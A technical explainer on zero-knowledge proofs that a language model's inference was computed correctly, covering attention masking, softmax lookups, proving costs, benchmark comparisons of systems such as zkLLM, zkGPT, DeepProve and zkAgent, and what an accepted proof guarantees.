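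The entries of QKᵀ still have too large a scale, and attention also requires dividing them by √d. In GPT-2, d is 64 and √d is 8. If queries, keys and scores all have a scale of 256, a single division by 256 · 8 = 2,048 does both. An entry of 524,288 becomes 256, the second score in the earlier example row. zkLLM skips this step because its exponential tables already account for the scale and √d.

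### Linking the steps

In the small example, sumcheck turned a claim about the scores into claims about the queries and keys. Qu and colleagues repeat this from the end of the model to the beginning. The verifier evaluates the output's polynomial at a random point and follows the resulting claim back through each layer until only claims about committed values and the public input remain. A final sumcheck merges these into one claim, which the prover proves against the commitments. Sun and colleagues also assemble their proofs in reverse order.

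The shared commitments ensure that each step uses the same values as the step before it. A dishonest prover might try to use the correct scores in the proof of QKᵀ and more convenient ones in the proof of softmax. Both proofs end in claims about the same committed matrix, so the prover would have to open one commitment to two different matrices, which the commitment scheme prevents.

Committing to the intermediate results also means the layers don't have to be proved one after another. The prover has already run the model and has every value, so it can check the last layer's roundings alongside the first layer's. Qu and colleagues use this to merge many small circuits into a wide, shallow one that uses all of a processor's threads. With 32 threads, merging cut the proving time for GPT-2 from 36.5 to 21.8 seconds.

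To link whole layers, Wang's NanoZK instead proves each layer separately and publishes a 32-byte hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Different machines can then prove different layers in parallel. But none of the circuits computes a hash, so the hashes alone can't show that two neighboring proofs used the same numbers. For the formal security proof, Wang uses a version with commitments at the boundaries between layers.

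### The causal mask

Ordinary software uses a causal mask to keep tokens from attending to later ones. It computes the whole square matrix of scores, then replaces the scores for later tokens with −∞, which softmax turns into zero, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains.

A finite field has no −∞, so Qu and colleagues define exponentials only for the allowed scores and add up only those in the denominator. In the product with V, the other entries of the matrix must be zero. The verifier knows where these zeros belong because the pattern is the same for every text.

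Suppose the example row, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, belongs to the third of four tokens. The mask removes the last score, so the exponentials are 256, 94 and 35, which add up to 385. With the values 10, 20 and 30, the output is (2,560 + 1,880 + 1,050)/385 = 14.26. Without the mask it would be 15.10.

The circuit must also take the row maximum from the allowed scores alone. This restriction doesn't appear in the zkGPT formula for the maximum. If the fourth token had a score of 8 and the circuit used that as the maximum, the allowed exponentials would round to 1, 0 and 0, as with the false maximum in an earlier section. The fourth token would then change the third token's output even though it got no weight.

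Sun and colleagues don't describe a mask for their zkAttn protocol. A prover could add one by subtracting a large public constant from every later score, so that the table for the highest digit returns zero. The resulting gaps would have to stay within the range that the digits can represent. The prover would still have to split every masked score into digits and look them up, which is nearly half of the work for a long text.

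### One division for each output

The circuit multiplies the exponentials by V before dividing by the row sum, as described earlier. For h heads, s tokens and rows of d numbers (here d is the full row length, 768 in GPT-2), Qu and colleagues count

3/2 · hs(s + 1) + sd

roundings per attention layer before fusion and

1/2 · hs(s + 1) + sd

after it. Each head has s(s + 1)/2 allowed scores, and fusion reduces the roundings per score from three to one. The term sd counts the outputs, which need one rounding each in both versions.

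| Tokens | Roundings before fusion | Roundings after fusion | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 43,584 | 30,912 | 29% |
| 128 | 395,520 | 197,376 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 19,679,232 | 7,084,032 | 64% |

Dividing each output instead of each attention weight adds no roundings, because each output has to be rounded anyway. This is true even at 32 tokens, where a layer has almost four times as many outputs as attention weights.

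The saving from fusion approaches two thirds as the text grows. Qu and colleagues measured fusion only at 32 tokens, so their results probably understate how much it helps attention in a long text. With fusion, doubling the text still roughly quadruples the roundings needed for the scores, which outnumber those for the outputs from 128 tokens on.

### Why the work grows with the square of the length

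Sumcheck avoids this growth for QKᵀ itself, because its work depends only on the size of Q and K, which doubles when the text doubles in length.

The shortcut of taking random combinations works for sums of products but not for exponentials, because the exponential of a combination of scores gives no useful information about the individual exponentials. The prover therefore has to commit to each exponential and look it up. The exponentials are then an input to the product with V, so the sumcheck for that product also has to go through all of them.

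Sun and colleagues report that the prover's work in zkAttn is proportional to the number of scores times the number of digits per score. The verifier's work is proportional to the square root of the number of scores, so doubling the text, which quadruples the number of scores, only doubles the verifier's work.

They also measured zkAttn separately, using the first layer of six OPT models and texts of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The longest text has 1,024 times as many scores as the shortest. The slowest proof took about 20 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. The largest proof was about 7 kilobytes, and the slowest verification took about 0.07 seconds. (OPT models accept at most 2,048 tokens, so the longest test shows only how the work grows.)

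The length of the text affected the results much more than the size of the model did. Sun and colleagues don't say whether each measurement covers one head or all the heads in a layer. This matters because each layer has 40 heads in OPT-13B and 12 in OPT-125M. The time for the complete model suggests that each measurement covers a whole layer. If the slowest case took 20 seconds at 4,096 tokens, it should take about 5 seconds at 2,048. At 5 seconds per head, the 1,600 heads of OPT-13B would need more than two hours, but the model's entire proof took 12 minutes.

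Espejel, in *Where transformer proof pressure appears*, tested much smaller circuits with a different proof system. Going from 32 to 64 tokens multiplied the number of lookups by 3.73 but increased the proof size by only 6% to 8%. The largest circuit, with four heads and 64 tokens, has 8,832 lookups. That is consistent with one lookup for each of the 8,320 allowed scores plus eight for each token, which would explain why the factor is slightly below 4. Even in these toy circuits, as in zkLLM, a longer text mainly adds work for the prover.

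### Proving a generated reply

A model generates one token per pass, as *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) describes, and each pass uses all the text so far. The simplest way to prove a reply is to prove each pass separately, so the first proof covers the prompt, the second covers the prompt and one new token, and so on.

Most of this work is repetition. If the text grows from one token to T tokens, the separate proofs cover T(T + 1)(T + 2)/6 scores per head in total, while the last pass alone contains T(T + 1)/2. The separate proofs therefore cover (T + 2)/3 times as many scores as the last pass, or about 171 times as many for 512 tokens.

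Ordinary software avoids the repetition by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. A prover could similarly pass commitments to the cache from one proof to the next. It would then need to prove only one new row of scores each time, but would still have to go through all the model's weights. One weight matrix in GPT-2 has 768 × 3,072 entries, about 2.4 million, while a token's row has 768. Sumcheck's work is proportional to the combined size of the matrix and the token rows, so 512 separate proofs take about 440 times as much work for this matrix as one proof for all 512 tokens.

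Gailly and colleagues give another reason not to put the generation process into a circuit. A circuit has fixed wiring, while the cache grows with every token. They say the circuit would have to either grow with the square of the text length or simulate reads and writes to a computer's memory.

DeepProve therefore certifies the finished text. The server generates the reply in the usual way. The prover then runs the prompt and reply through the model together and proves that single pass, from the embedding lookup to finding the highest-scoring next token at each position. The reply is correct if each of its tokens matches the highest-scoring token found at the position before it.

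The causal mask makes this valid. Normalization and the feed-forward layers process each token's row separately, and attention brings in rows only from earlier tokens, so a token's row doesn't depend on later text in any layer. In the masked example above, the third token's output is 14.26 whether or not the text continues. The single pass therefore contains exactly the rows that the model computed while generating the text.

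The tokens can then be checked in order. The prompt determines the first token of the reply. Once that token is known to be right, the prompt and the first token determine the second, and so on. A wrong token would fail its own check, even if every later token correctly continued from it.

With integers, the argument also requires that later tokens do not affect rounding. Many quantization methods choose the scale from the largest number in the current input. Suppose the scale maps the largest number to 127. If the largest number is 1, a value of 0.3 becomes 38, which represents 0.299. If a later token adds a value of 10, the same 0.3 becomes 4, which represents 0.315. The row of an earlier token would then change after the model had already used it to choose the next token.

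*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by choosing the scales from the model's weights, so they are the same for every input. The paper describes its scheme as unconditionally complete, meaning that an honest prover can prove the result for any text. Without this property, a scheme with fixed scales could fail when an unusual input produces a number that is too large.

zkAgent applies the single-pass method to AI agents, which alternate between generating text and using tools such as a search service or a program. The transcript of a whole session, including the tools' results, goes through the model once. For a 512-token transcript with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues report a proving time 767 times shorter than zkGPT's, and avoiding the repeated passes probably accounts for much of that.

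zkAgent includes separate proofs of where the tools' results came from, because the model didn't write those results and comparing them with its predictions would be pointless. One kind of proof shows that data arrived over an encrypted connection to a particular server, and another shows that a program ran correctly. Without these proofs, a provider could invent a search result and then give a valid proof of how the model responded to it.

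Both systems also cover steps that zkGPT leaves out. The zkGPT circuit takes the embeddings as a public input and stops at the model's output vectors, so it doesn't cover converting tokens into embeddings or choosing the next token.

Even in a single pass, the number of scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. Lagrange, which develops DeepProve, reports in its *Engineering updates* that the system progressed from 10 tokens to GPT-2's full 1,024 on the same hardware. That is about 100 times as many tokens and almost 10,000 times as many scores per head.

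### Newer kinds of attention

DeepProve's second model, Google's Gemma 3, differs from GPT-2 in ways that affect the circuit. Shapefin's *Lagrange Labs achieves first cryptographic proof of Google's Gemma3 LLM inference* lists shared keys and values, rotary position embeddings, two kinds of attention mask and many more RMSNorm layers.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share the same keys and values to make the cache smaller (Raschka, *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*). This also saves the prover some work. If four query heads share one set, the prover computes and commits to one K and one V instead of four of each. But each query head still has its own scores, so the number of exponentials stays the same, and the saving matters less as the text gets longer.

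Gemma 3 also handles word order differently. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position to its embedding, once, before the first layer. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer. They treat the numbers in a query or key as pairs, and turn the pair (x, y) of the token at position m into

(x · cos(mφ) − y · sin(mφ), x · sin(mφ) + y · cos(mφ)).

The angle φ differs from pair to pair. Because both the query and the key rotate, the positions of the two tokens affect their product only through the distance between them. Suppose φ is 60° and a query and a key both contain the pair (1, 0). At positions 3 and 2, the pairs rotate by 180° and 120°, and their product is cos(60°) = 0.5. The product is also 0.5 at positions 8 and 7, which are the same distance apart.

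The sines and cosines in RoPE depend only on the position and are the same for every text. Both parties can compute them in advance as public constants, so the circuit needs no lookups for them. Sun and colleagues prove the rotation as another matrix multiplication. Rounding the constants changes the result slightly. At a scale of 256, the cosine and sine of 60° become 128 and 222, so a rotation by 60° makes a pair 0.1% longer than it should be. The circuit also has to rescale the rotated numbers, either immediately or as part of a later rounding.

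According to FlashInfer, Gemma 3 uses two base values for these angles, so a circuit needs two sets of constants. Gemma 3 also applies RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before multiplying them. All of this adds work per token but not per score.

Sliding windows reduce the number of scores, because each token in a local attention layer attends only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. A global layer covers the whole text. Gemma 3 and its successor, Gemma 4, alternate between the two. According to AI Engineer, Gemma 4 usually has five local layers for each global one, with a window of 1,024 tokens in the larger models. In a text of 16,384 tokens, a head then has about 16 million scores in a local layer and 134 million in a global one. The window changes only the mask, which is public, so the prover can leave out the scores outside the window.

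noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the speed of Attestable, a prover for Gemma 4 31B, on one H100 graphics processor. The speed was 77 tokens per second for four sequences of about 4,000 tokens and 53 for a single sequence of about 16,000, a fall of 31% for the same total number of tokens. With the windows, the long sequence has about twice as many scores as the four short ones together. It would have four times as many if every layer were global. These are early results, and the developers haven't published the total proving time or the memory used.

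One proof design can support several models. Lagrange describes a single component in DeepProve for general sums of products, which can express QKᵀ, the product with V and the multiplications by weight matrices. *zkLLMPoT* uses one formulation for ordinary attention, grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention, which reconstructs keys and values from a shorter, compressed vector. The formulation accepts either added or rotary position encodings. All of these variants still apply softmax to each row of scores, so the same exponential tables and row-sum checks apply.

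## What does proving these operations cost?

zkGPT takes 21.8 seconds to prove that GPT-2 processed a text of 32 tokens correctly, and lookups account for 12.1 of those seconds. Qu and colleagues also timed the prover without constraint fusion, which removes roundings, and without the merging of small circuits that keeps all 32 processor threads busy.

| Part of the proof | Without fusion | Without merged circuits | With both |
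|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to supplied values | 1.5 s | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Sumchecks for the circuit's layers | 6.0 s | 20.3 s | 5.7 s |
| Combining the resulting claims | 3.3 s | 3.1 s | 3.2 s |
| Lookups | 22.4 s | 12.3 s | 12.1 s |
| Total | 33.2 s | 36.5 s | 21.8 s |

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation when the model runs, but only a small part of the proving time. On a single thread, the standard sumcheck method takes 9.8 seconds to prove the multiplications for all of GPT-2's weight matrices. Qu and colleagues reduce this to 1.5 seconds by grouping the multiplications, skipping the zeros that pad the matrices, and precomputing products, which works because the integers are small.

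Softmax accounts for few of the lookups in this proof. At 32 tokens, a layer of GPT-2 has 6,336 attention scores, each needing one rounding and one exponential. At one rounding per number, the queries, keys and values need 73,728 roundings, the two normalizations about 49,000, and the feed-forward layer more than 120,000. About 2% of a layer's roundings are for attention scores, so most of the 12.1 seconds must be spent on range checks for ordinary rescaling.

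At 512 tokens, softmax takes 56% to 64% of the proving time in *zkLLMPoT* for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, or somewhere between 23 and 38 seconds. The matrix products that involve the scores add 4.6 seconds for a Qwen model with 12 heads per layer and 10.3 seconds for OPT-1.3B, which has 32. Multiplying by all the weight matrices takes only 4.1 to 6.0 seconds, and the activation function takes 3.0 to 5.0. A text with 16 times as many tokens has about 250 times as many scores but only 16 times as many of the other numbers, which probably explains most of the difference from zkGPT.

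The number of attention scores also helps explain why proving time grows much more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT*, a 104-fold increase in parameters, from 125 million to 13 billion, multiplies proving time by 8.3. Sun and colleagues report 73.9 seconds for OPT-125M and 713 seconds for OPT-13B, a factor of 9.6. The total number of attention heads in these two OPT models rises from 144 to 1,600, a factor of 11, and the number of scores rises with it.

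### Reported times and proof sizes

Several systems have published timings. ZKML (2024), by Chen and colleagues, compiles models into circuits for a general-purpose proof system. Hao and colleagues developed a digit-based method, which Lu and colleagues (2024) improved. Both methods use a technique called VOLE, which requires the prover and the verifier to exchange gigabytes of data.

Three mathematicians founded the Israeli startup Attestable in 2025, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. The company wants to let AI laboratories prove to outsiders that they run their systems securely. It published its first benchmarks in August 2026, and noze recorded them. In November 2026, Anthropic presented FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a model the provider had committed to.

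The rows marked 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In the table, we assume that Qu and colleagues ran the older systems on GPT-2 with the same 32 tokens they used for zkGPT.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving | Verification | Proof size | What the figures cover | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2 | 32 | CPU, 32 threads | 4,026 s | 12.1 s | 7.8 KB | One pass | Qu and colleagues |
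| Hao and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 | 32 | CPU, one thread | 6,096 s | — | 6.85 GB | Sum of times for separate operations | Qu and colleagues |
| Lu and colleagues (2024) | GPT-2 | 32 | CPU, 32 threads | 112.3 s | 31.4 s | 2.24 GB | One pass | Qu and colleagues |
| zkLLM (2024) | GPT-2 | 32 | A100 | 15.8 s | 0.54 s | 126 KB | One pass | Qu and colleagues |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 KB | One pass (disputed) | Sun and colleagues |
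| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 32 | CPU, 32 threads | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 KB | One pass, without embedding or choice of token | Qu and colleagues |
| NanoZK (2026) | One block, 128 numbers per row | — | CPU | 94.2 s | 1.7 s (attention) | 5.7 KB | One small transformer block | Wang |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | OPT-1.3B | 512 | A100 | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB | Sum of times for the main operations | *zkLLMPoT* |
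| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | — | — | 174 tokens/min | 1–3.7 s | — | Whole reply | Gailly and colleagues |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | — | — | 86 tokens/min | 1–3.7 s | — | Whole reply | Gailly and colleagues |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2 | 512 | — | 0.40 s/token | 0.42 s | — | Whole transcript, with tool results | Wang and colleagues |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4 31B | 16,000 | H100 | 53 tokens/s | 0.16–0.65 s | 4.35–7.92 MiB | Inference with integer matrix products | noze |
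| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | — | H100 | 110 tokens/s | — | — | Reply from committed weights | Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* |

On GPT-2, DeepProve proves 174 tokens per minute, or 0.34 seconds per token, which is about as fast as zkAgent. Gailly and colleagues raise DeepProve's rate to 1,855 tokens per minute by distributing the work over several machines. zkAgent took 99.7 seconds to prove a session of a real coding assistant, and verification took 0.28 seconds.

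### Why the rows are hard to compare

Dividing proving time by the number of tokens makes systems tested on long texts look faster. By this measure, zkGPT takes 0.68 seconds per token for GPT-2, while zkLLM takes 0.39 for a model about 100 times larger. With 32 tokens, zkLLM takes 15.8 seconds for GPT-2. With 2,048 tokens, it takes 73.9 seconds for OPT-125M, which has the same number of layers and heads. The text is 64 times as long, but the proof takes less than five times as long. Much of the work at 32 tokens must therefore be work that doesn't depend on the text's length, such as handling the weights and the tables of 65,536 entries.

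Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT uses its hardware better than zkLLM, but their comparison overstates the advantage of zkLLM's GPU. They compare the A100's 312 trillion operations per second with their own processor's 10.2 trillion. The 312 trillion figure applies to matrix multiplication with 16-bit numbers, while zkLLM calculates with 255-bit integers on the GPU's ordinary cores, which are much slower.

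The 279-fold speedup that Qu and colleagues report over Hao and colleagues has a similar problem, because it compares zkGPT on 32 threads with times that Hao and colleagues measured on one. On a single thread and without its optimizations, zkGPT takes 319.6 seconds, which is 19 times faster than Hao and colleagues' method.

Qu and colleagues published their code for zkGPT, and *zkLLMPoT* builds on zkLLM's code. But Wang writes that no comparison on the same hardware is possible because neither zkGPT nor zkLLM has a public implementation.

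The proving times also exclude the time needed to commit to the model's weights. For LLaMA-2-13B, zkLLM takes 986 seconds to do this, longer than the proof itself, and produces an 11 MB commitment. In *zkLLMPoT*, the commitment takes 138 to 206 seconds for models whose proofs take 41 to 59 seconds. A provider needs to commit only once per model, so the added time hardly matters for a service that proves thousands of replies, but it does for an auditor who wants a single proof.

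With VOLE, the data transfer is part of the proving time. At the 500 megabits per second that Qu and colleagues assumed, sending 2.24 GB takes 36 seconds, almost a third of the proving time for Lu and colleagues' system. The verifier also has to take part in the exchange, so it can't pass the proof on for someone else to check. With zkGPT, anyone can download the 101 KB proof and check it.

*zkLLMPoT* estimated each model's proving time without timing a complete proof. It timed each type of operation on synthetic numbers, interpolated some of the times for the non-linear ones, and added up the times according to the model's dimensions. The measurements required a GPU with no other users, because the same operations took up to 70 times as long when other programs shared it.

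NanoZK's figures for GPT-2 are projections. Wang measured attention proofs for vectors of up to 256 numbers, and one proof at 256 took 184 seconds on a CPU. For GPT-2's vectors of 768 numbers, Wang expects about 25 seconds on a GPU. The circuit has four times as many rows at that size, so the estimate matches 4 · 184 = 736 seconds divided by 30, the largest GPU speedup Wang considers. The smallest, 15, would give 49 seconds.

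Wang projects that a complete block would take 68 seconds, made up of those 25 seconds and 43 seconds for the feed-forward part. The 43 seconds include a setup that the prover can reuse. Without that setup, the feed-forward part takes 6.3 seconds, and the block would take about 31. In a comparison with other systems, Wang lists 68 seconds for one block and 21.8 seconds for all twelve blocks in zkGPT.

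Part of zkAgent's 767-fold speedup over zkGPT comes from proving the whole text in a single pass. For 512 tokens, proving each token separately takes about 171 times as much work on attention scores, about 256 times as much on other intermediate results, and 512 times as much on the weights. The single pass therefore accounts for a factor of between 171 and 512, which leaves a factor of 1.5 to 4.5 for all of zkAgent's other improvements combined.

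### The fastest systems

zkLLM proves LLaMA-2-13B in 803 seconds, or 2.6 tokens per second. Attestable reports 20 times that rate for a model more than twice as large, and FlashProve is faster still. All three use one data-center GPU, but the H100 is newer and faster than the A100. Some of the gain comes from hardware, but probably not most of it.

Attestable's result is difficult to check. noze points out that the company doesn't name its proof system or publish a security analysis of it, and that as of August 12 outsiders had no software to repeat the benchmarks with. If the published rate of 53 tokens per second covers the whole proof, proving a 16,000-token text takes about five minutes.

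The system has a stated limit of 16,000 tokens, one sixteenth of what Gemma 4 31B can process. It also converts matrix multiplications to integers, but Attestable says the system proves all non-linear operations in floating-point arithmetic, which would include softmax and normalization.

FlashProve's model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. By that measure, it needs less computation per token than Gemma 4 31B.

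Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If this compares proving with ordinary inference on the same hardware, the GPU could process roughly 7,700 to 10,500 tokens per second without a proof. Another paper reports that a small network takes 0.008 seconds to run and 0.6 seconds to prove, from which noze calculates a similar ratio of 75. That paper itself gives a factor of about 1,000.

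### The dispute over coverage

Gailly and colleagues call DeepProve the first system to efficiently verify a full inference. They say zkLLM handles only specific components, such as softmax, and zkGPT is a partial proof of concept for a single token. But Sun and colleagues report that zkLLM can prove "the entire inference process" in less than 15 minutes.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "inference," which Sun and colleagues use for one pass through the model and Gailly and colleagues use for generating every token of a reply. Neither older system proves an inference in the second sense. The description of zkGPT is also fair, since its circuit leaves out the embeddings and the choice of the next token.

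The phrase "only specific components" is too narrow for zkLLM. Sun and colleagues describe proofs for matrix products, activation functions, normalization and softmax, and they give times, memory use and perplexities for eight complete models. Wang and colleagues more accurately describe the older systems as proving the transformer's computation for a single inference, but not the rest of the pipeline, long replies or tool use.

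Still, the 188 KB that zkLLM reports for its LLaMA-2-13B proof probably exclude the commitments to intermediate results. The protocol requires the prover to commit to nine values for each of about 6.7 billion scores, or about 60 billion values in total. zkLLM uses the Hyrax commitment scheme, in which a commitment to N values normally contains about √N points on an elliptic curve. For 60 billion values, that is about 245,000 points of 48 bytes each, or 12 MB. *zkLLMPoT* uses the same kind of commitment, and its proofs take up 17 to 20 MiB for much smaller models and shorter texts.

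For OPT-1.3B, zkLLM takes 221 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens and *zkLLMPoT* takes 58.8 seconds to prove 512. The longer text has 16 times as many attention scores, yet its proof takes less than four times as long, although the two systems share GPU code. The newer prover, *zkLLMPoT*, may be less efficient, and GPUs work better with large matrices. The zkLLM measurements may also omit some of the work.

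### Can a simpler function make a lookup cheaper?

Lookups take much of the proving time. Jo proves that replacing the exponential with a function that is easier to look up can't reduce the main part of the work in one type of lookup argument. This type represents each lookup by a one-hot vector, a list with a single 1 and otherwise zeros.

Suppose a table contains the exponentials 256, 94, 35 and 13 for gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3. To look up the gap 2, the prover commits to the vector (0, 0, 1, 0). The circuit checks that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. The result is then

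0 · 256 + 0 · 94 + 1 · 35 + 0 · 13 = 35.

The work for each lookup depends only on which row the prover reads. If the table contained squares or random numbers instead, the prover would commit to the same vector and prove the same facts about it. The table's values enter the proof only at the end, when the prover uses sumcheck to prove all the results together. The prover first combines the vectors into one with random factors, so it goes through the table once per proof rather than once per lookup.

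Jo calls this a separation principle. According to this principle, a function's low degree, symmetry, or similar mathematical structure doesn't reduce the work per lookup. For example, replacing the exponential with a parabola wouldn't reduce this work if the prover still made the same lookups. Structure can reduce only the work of going through the table, such as when a short formula gives the table's combined value.

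That remaining work is small if the proof contains many more lookups than the table has rows. GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens needs about 75.6 million exponentials, over 1,000 times the 65,536 rows of a 16-bit table. With 32 tokens, the table adds almost as much work as the lookups.

If deeper models needed more precise integers, the table would grow and could eventually account for most of the work. Jo rules this out with the earlier argument that one precision is enough at every depth if σ stays above some minimum. The claim that the table stays a small part of the work depends on this assumption, though the separation does not.

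The principle doesn't cover every lookup argument. In zkGPT's Lasso, the table's structure matters because the prover can split a range table but not a table of rounded exponentials. zkLLM's tlookup doesn't use one-hot vectors either, but a similar conclusion seems to hold because the prover computes one inverse per lookup whatever function the table contains.

Jo's result also does not rule out making different lookups. Constraint fusion removes range checks altogether, and zkLLM splits gaps into digits, which changes the rows the prover reads.

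The length of the one-hot vectors can also be chosen. For a 16-bit input, a single vector has 65,536 entries. Splitting the input into two 8-bit digits gives two vectors with 512 entries in total, and splitting it into four 4-bit digits gives four vectors with 64 in total. Shorter vectors leave the prover fewer entries to commit to, but the sumcheck has to multiply more factors. Jo shortened the proving time by adjusting the vector length, without changing any bit of the result, and the software's developers adopted the change.

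Jo also measured how the work grows with the number of layers in EZKL and Jolt Atlas, two independent systems that generate proofs for neural networks. The EZKL measurements can support the claim that the work grows almost in proportion to the number of layers. They don't test the separation principle, which follows from the construction of the lookup argument, because EZKL builds on halo2, whose lookups don't use one-hot vectors.

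## What does an accepted proof guarantee?

An accepted proof of inference shows that a particular integer function, applied to the committed weights and a known prompt, gives the stated reply. Hao and colleagues define soundness to mean that a false result passes verification only with negligible probability. In Sable this probability is about 2⁻¹⁰³ per attempt, so a prover that makes 2⁶⁰ attempts to pass a false result succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁴³.

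The function includes the lookup tables, scales and tolerances as well as the weights. Solberg therefore has the verifier get a digest of these constants from a public registry, not from the server.

For an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment to the weights from the published files. For a closed model, the commitment only shows that the provider used the same weights for every reply proved against it. A provider that committed to a small model could prove every reply and still sell the replies under a larger model's name. To rule this out, someone the customers trust would have to inspect the weights once and match them to the commitment.

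Proof systems also differ in how much of the reply they cover. Sable covers every token, including the random choices, which depend on a number supplied by the customer. It also proves that the model stopped where it should have. Without that check, a server could cut a reply short and still prove it valid. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, and by default each of its proofs checks only one token.

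### When the integer model picks a different token

The statement being proved does not involve the floating-point model. A language model chooses the next token by giving every possible token a score, called a logit, and in the simplest case picking the highest. The integer model picks a different token when its errors raise another token's logit above that of the original top token. Suppose the floating-point logits of the top two tokens are 7.30 and 7.10, and converting the model to integers changes each by up to 0.15. The gap of 0.20 can then change by up to 0.30, which is enough to reverse their order. If the gap were more than 0.30, the choice would stay the same.

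Solberg measured how often Sable's integer models pick the same token as the originals on WikiText-2. They agreed at 86.3% of positions for Qwen2.5-32B, 82.4% for Qwen3-32B and 88.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some disagreement is normal for compressed models. Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original at 93.9% and 95.5% of positions. FlashProve's integer model agreed with its original at 93.2% of positions on one set of texts and 90.6% on another.

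If disagreements were independent from token to token, an agreement rate of 86.3% would make only about 5% of 20-token replies identical. The real figure is probably higher, because a model's own replies tend to be more predictable than encyclopedia articles. A different reply isn't necessarily worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B solved 88.0% and the original 88.6%.

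Softmax doesn't cause the disagreements in Sable. When Solberg replaced the integer softmax with a double-precision one, using the same integer scores, perplexity barely changed, from 5.580 to 5.588 (the original model's is 5.151). Storing queries and keys with 12 bits instead of 8 removed 37% of the gap in log perplexity. This fits Emadi's result that errors in the scores can reach the attention weights at nearly full size. Solberg estimates that the extra bits would make proving 30% slower for 4,096 tokens and 68% slower for 16,384.

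The disagreement doesn't weaken the proof if the provider serves the integer model, because the customer receives the reply that the proof covers. If the provider serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one, it has no valid proof of the reply it sent whenever the two models' replies differ. Song sees this as a more fundamental problem with integer models than their cost.

### How many shifts zkLLM accepts

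Even for a fixed integer model, a proof may allow more than one result. zkLLM's circuit checks the shift only through the sum of the row's attention weights. Sun and colleagues allow any sum from (1 − ε)θ to (1 + ε)θ, where θ is the output scale and ε is the tolerance.

Let ẑ be the exact shift and c the integer the prover uses. Apart from rounding in the tables, using c instead of ẑ multiplies every weight in the row by exp((ẑ − c)/(γ√d)). The exact weights sum to θ, so the circuit accepts c if

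1 − ε ≤ exp((ẑ − c)/(γ√d)) ≤ 1 + ε.

Taking logarithms gives

ẑ − γ√d · ln(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ ẑ − γ√d · ln(1 − ε).

For small ε, ln(1 + ε) is about ε and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε. The interval is therefore about 2εγ√d long and contains about that many integers. For ε = 0.01, γ = 2¹⁶ and d = 64, this is 2 · 0.01 · 65,536 · 8, or roughly 10,500 accepted shifts. (Here γ is the effective scale of zkLLM's scores, without the 48 low bits that the exponential ignores.)

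In the example row, γ√d is 256, so the formula predicts about five accepted shifts. The table shows the circuit's results with the two small exponential tables from the earlier sections and a tolerance of 1%. The last column is the attention output when the four tokens have values 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| Shift | Row sum | Accepted? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 622 | 66,308 | no | |
| 623 | 66,034 | yes | 15.22 |
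| 624 | 65,760 | yes | 15.16 |
| 625 | 65,760 | yes | 15.16 |
| 626 | 65,486 | yes | 15.10 |
| 627 | 65,212 | yes | 15.03 |
| 628 | 64,938 | yes | 14.97 |
| 629 | 64,664 | no | |

Six shifts pass, and they give five different rows of attention weights. An honest prover would use a shift of 625, but the verifier can't tell whether the prover did.

### What a prover can do with the tolerance

The exponential tables are public and every score in a row uses the same shift, so the prover can't change one weight without changing the others. In all six accepted cases, the four weights have the ratio 176 : 65 : 24 : 9. The prover can make the whole row about 1% larger or smaller but can't move attention from one token to another.

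However, the prover can choose a different shift for every row of every head. OPT-13B has 1,600 attention heads, so a text of 2,048 tokens has about 3.3 million rows. If two candidates for the next token are nearly tied, a dishonest prover could search for a combination of shifts that makes its preferred token win. This wouldn't save any computation, so it wouldn't help a provider that wants to substitute a cheaper model, but it could help one that wants to influence a particular answer.

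The published error bounds don't establish how large such changes could become. Theorem 7.1 in the zkLLM paper covers a single row, and the perplexity measurements used honestly computed shifts. Emadi's bounds apply to one attention layer at a time. The bound by Budzinskiy and colleagues covers many layers, but with LayerNorm it allows a 1% change to grow to more than 100% after two layers.

zkLLM could remove most of this freedom by dividing each attention output by the row's actual sum, which the prover has already committed to. In the example, all six accepted shifts would then give 15.11. As in zkGPT, this wouldn't add any roundings.

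### One valid result for each rounding

The prover cannot choose the result of dividing by the sum of the exponentials, because the double inequality shown earlier accepts exactly one integer as long as range checks prevent wraparound. If the circuit also enforces the row maximum and every exponential comes from a fixed table, the scores determine the entire softmax result.

Solberg proves this property for all of Sable. Given the committed weights and inputs in the allowed range, each operation has exactly one output that satisfies the circuit. Any set of values that passes all the checks is therefore the correct execution of the integer model. The output is unique even when two tokens share the highest logit, because the tie goes to the token with the lower number.

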